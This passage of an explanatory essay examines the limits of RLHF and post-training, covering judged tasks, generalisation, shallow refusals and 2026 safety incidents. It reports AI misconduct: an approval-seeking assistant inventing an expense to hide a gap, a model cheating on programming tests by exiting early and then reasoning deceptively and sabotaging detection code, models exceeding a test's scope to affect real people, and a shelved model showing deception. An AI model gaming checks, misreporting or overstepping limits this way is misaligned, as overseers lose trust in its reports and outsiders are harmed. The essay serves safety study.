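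Kenton and colleagues list tasks that still need a judge, including summarising long documents, reviewing what a coding agent has done, open-ended research and trading off people's values. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Many important jobs combine parts that a program can check with parts that need a judge. For example, a program can check that a medical summary includes the patient's current drugs, but it can less easily check whether the summary leaves out a detail that should have worried the doctor.

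Checks can also miss faults in the tasks they cover. A check on the final answer accepts a correct number reached by bad reasoning, and it cannot grade a proof, where the reasoning is the answer. Each step can be checked separately, but the evidence for this approach comes mainly from maths and code, where the steps often have checkable answers. Even when a program verifies every line of a formal proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. When the reward for a large code change depends on tests, code with faults the tests miss can still be rewarded.

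In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems was also much larger for the policy trained with an automatic check than for the policies trained with a judge. The researchers do not yet know why.

### Whether these methods need fewer experts

Having a model compare answers using written principles reduces the number of judgements people have to make, but each remaining decision affects more of the training. In *Constitutional AI*, a model used 16 principles to make about 183,000 comparisons, or more than 11,000 per principle on average. A badly worded principle can therefore spoil thousands of comparisons in the same direction, more than a careless rater would.

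Writing good principles takes more skill than people might expect. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Dozens of people at OpenAI, including safety, policy and legal staff, have contributed text to the Spec. As with a training recipe, other developers can copy the document more easily than they can gain the experience of revising it.

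The other methods need experts too. CriticGPT learned from bugs that experienced programmers had planted, and versions trained without those bugs were much worse. DeepMind's researchers had to try different limits before their debates worked. Automatic checks need someone to write tests that are hard to cheat. Elasky and colleagues point out that attempts to make AI feedback more reliable often bring human experts back to design rubrics and select data. Specialists already write such rubrics for AI companies.

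Models can do part of this work. Claude revises its own training answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, and agents that carry out post-training could also write tests. A developer would still need to check whether those tests were good. For maths, it can compare the results with known answers, as DeepMind did. Open-ended research and contested questions of values have no known answers to compare against, so the developer again has to ask people whose judgement it trusts.

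## Whether trained behaviour holds in new situations

Even when raters can judge an answer perfectly, they judge only the answers in front of them. A popular assistant will meet many situations that no rater saw, so RLHF also depends on the last of the four assumptions, that trained behaviour carries over. A developer who says that training worked could be making any of three claims:

- The assistant behaves well on prompts like those in its training.
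- It behaves well in other situations.
- It has the aims its trainers intended.

High scores on sampled answers are direct evidence that the assistant behaves well on similar prompts, as long as the raters and the reward model scored accurately. To conclude that it also behaves well elsewhere, the developer has to assume that new situations resemble the old ones in whatever features the policy learned to respond to. The scores are weakest as evidence of the assistant's aims, because raters and reward models score what it writes, and different aims can produce the same text.

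### Two assistants with the same answers

Suppose two assistants give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every training prompt, but one aims to tell users the truth and the other aims to win the approval of whoever checks its work. The raters can check every answer in training, so honesty is also the best way to win approval. Both assistants explain, for example, that 1900 was not a leap year, and both earn the same reward.

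The developer then asks each assistant to reconcile a company's accounts overnight. The manager will read only the last line of the report. The accounts are £400 out. The truthful assistant reports the gap, while the approval-seeking one invents a £400 expense and reports that the accounts balance.

Bayes' rule shows how little the training answers help to tell the two apart. Write T for the truthful assistant and S for the approval-seeking one:

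P(T given the answers) / P(S given the answers) = [P(answers if T) / P(answers if S)] × [P(T) / P(S)].

The two assistants are equally likely to produce the training answers, so the first fraction on the right is 1. If these are the only two possibilities and the developer initially puts the chance of having the approval-seeker at one in ten, it is still one in ten after a million perfect training answers.

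The developer could test the assistant with fake accounts that contain a gap. This works only if the assistant cannot tell that it is being tested, since an assistant that seeks approval will report the gap if it suspects a test.

The thought experiment leaves out a lot. Training may be much more likely to produce the truthful assistant, perhaps because its aim is simpler or more common in the base model's training text. A real model may also have no single aim, only a collection of habits that vary with the situation. But any confidence about aims has to come from arguments like these, from tests in other situations, or from inspecting the model's internal workings, not from more reward on the same prompts.

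### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a learned program that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, although that goal led to good results in training. They stress that this can happen even when the reward is correct. Sycophancy usually has a different cause. If raters prefer agreement, the reward itself is wrong.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a standard example from a video game. The program earned a reward for collecting a coin and for nothing else, which is exactly what its trainers wanted. But in training the coin was nearly always at the end of the level, and the program learned to go to the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still ran to the end.

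A program that kept falling into pits on new levels would have a different problem, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. Better training in how the game works should reduce it. The program that runs past the coin plays well but pursues the wrong goal. Making it a better player could make matters worse, because it would pursue that goal more effectively.

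Something similar could happen to an assistant. In an ordinary chat, finishing the task and staying within the user's instructions rarely conflict, so training on chats gives little information about which goal a model will put first. The two goals conflict much more often once the model can run commands and spend money. The problem is harder to diagnose in a language model than in the game, because one bad action could also come from a misunderstanding or a lapse in skill.

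### Evidence that RLHF carries over well

In controlled comparisons, RLHF has carried over to new prompts better than imitation has, though the arguments above show what could go wrong. Kirk and colleagues, whose study also found the loss of variety, trained summarisers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and trained instruction-following models and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of instructions. The RLHF models beat those given only supervised fine-tuning, and their advantage tended to grow as the test prompts became less like the training ones. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that their models, trained on Reddit posts but not on news, wrote news summaries nearly as good as human ones.

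This may be partly because a policy in RLHF learns from its own good and bad attempts, while supervised fine-tuning shows it only the examples. However, these studies measured the quality of summaries and answers, not whether a model would stay honest when nobody was checking.

RLHF and the rest of post-training also make assistants far safer in ordinary use. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two open base models, and the assistants that Meta and Google had built from them, on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time and the assistant never did. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. Even with the problems described below, the assistants are clearly a better choice than the base models for a public product.

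### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The same researchers found that much of this safety depended on how an answer began. The assistant version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. When the researchers made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text, where detailed instructions seldom follow such an apology.

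Post-training seems to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base models and the assistants gave to each successive token of a harmful answer. They differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. A simplified formula shows why this is fragile:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a harmful start × chance of continuing after that start.

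Suppose a base model starts to comply with harmful requests 70% of the time and always continues once it has started. Training that cuts the chance of starting to 1% also cuts the overall rate of compliance to 1%, and the assistant looks safe. If something later raises the chance of starting to 20%, the overall rate rises to 20% too. If training had also cut the chance of continuing to 5%, the overall rate would be only 1%.

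RLHF has trouble changing the second number because it trains on the policy's own answers. Once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful start, so the reward model has little chance to penalise what would come next. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap because people don't naturally write examples that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse.

Qi and colleagues therefore made such examples artificially. They fine-tuned Llama 2's assistant on 256 of them, and on harmless instructions included to preserve its usual answers. When an answer already began with ten tokens of harmful material, the assistant went on to produce a harmful answer 51.5% of the time before this training and 2.9% of the time afterwards. It remained nearly as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

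A more recent fix changes how developers use comparisons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard direct preference optimization (DPO).

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models often contain a usable signal of harmful text that their answers don't reveal. Chat models use a special token to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted this token partway through an answer and read the model's internal activations at that point. These activations clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, and did so better as the answer went on. Activations at ordinary words were much less informative. A developer could use this signal to stop a harmful answer partway through,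 without retraining the model.

Leading developers have also made progress on refusals. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that new training techniques made the model significantly harder to talk out of its refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sequences of actions. The company bases this on its own tests and on attempts by internal and external testers to get past the refusals.

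### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant further for a narrower job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can weaken the assistant's refusals even when the new data is harmless and nobody intends to weaken them. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 2's assistant, whose rate of harmful answers was 1.5% before the further fine-tuning.

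| Harmless training data | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers with the first tokens protected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The first few words probably matter here too. A model that learns to begin every reply with a summary or a database query is less likely to begin with an apology. The protected version discourages large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and constrains the later ones much less. Qi and colleagues show that this amounts to using a separate KL penalty for each position in the answer, with a high penalty at the start. It lowered scores very little on two of the tasks but by about four points in maths.

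The same ordinary fine-tuning raised the Gemma assistant's rate from 1.8% to only 2.9% at most, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. The models tested were small and are now more than two years old, so these figures don't predict what would happen to a current one. They are still a good reason to test refusals again after any further training, even if the data looks harmless.

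### Cheating on programming tasks and its wider effects

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested how far bad behaviour learned in one kind of task spreads to others. The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either extra training documents or its prompt. One trick was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

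The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in half its responses, sometimes planning to hide a harmful goal behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers used it in Claude Code, a programming tool, to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

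The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it used tools and took actions. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. The result is unusually clear because the researchers could compare the same model before and after RLHF.

Three remedies worked:

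- **Preventing the cheating.** Developers can close the loopholes or penalise cheating during training. If the model never learns to cheat, the wider misbehaviour does not follow.
- **Varying the RLHF prompts.** Adding agent tasks to the safety training improved behaviour in agent tasks too.
- **Giving permission to cheat.** The researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

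The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, sounds perverse because it gives the model permission to cheat. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its trainers' wishes also picks up other traits that go with breaking rules, while one that cheats with permission is following instructions. The remedy doesn't stop the cheating itself, so developers would still want to close the loopholes.

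The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat from training scored by automatic checks, not from RLHF, which only partly fixed the problem. The fix was incomplete at least partly because of the prompts the developers chose. Skilled people can choose better prompts, but they still have to think of the right kinds of situation in advance.

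### Leading models in 2026

A year later, models with much more elaborate training still had trouble in agent tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

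*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault would be expected in a model that had learned to put finishing the task above staying within its limits, but a model with acceptable aims and poor judgement might have acted the same way.

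Anthropic has not been consistent in explaining incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the criticisms of the company a letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in a statement that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet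 the Bar'*.

OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers, yet its complete post-training process still produced a model that its own staff would not release. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had improved at refusing dangerous requests, but that is a different skill from reporting honestly and staying within a task, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. OpenAI's tests caught the problems before release this time, unlike with the GPT-4o update.

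The decision doesn't show whether RLHF was at fault. Raters may have rewarded confident reports of success, automatic checks may have rewarded finishing by any means, or the problem may have come from an interaction between training stages. To find out, OpenAI would need to train copies of the model that differed in only one stage and give them the same tests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only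 from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is cautious about what training can guarantee, calling it only "somewhat unlikely" that training gave these models severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and remains undetected. It strengthens this to "very unlikely" by also considering the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the finished models. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than it expects. The approval-seeking assistant would go undetected for the same reasons.

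METR's verdict covers the whole system, so it shows the effect of RLHF no more clearly than OpenAI's decision does. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would get the same low rating whether its RLHF had gone well or badly. The verdict also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If limited ability is the main reason for the low risk, each more capable model needs a new assessment, even if its developers train it in exactly the same way.
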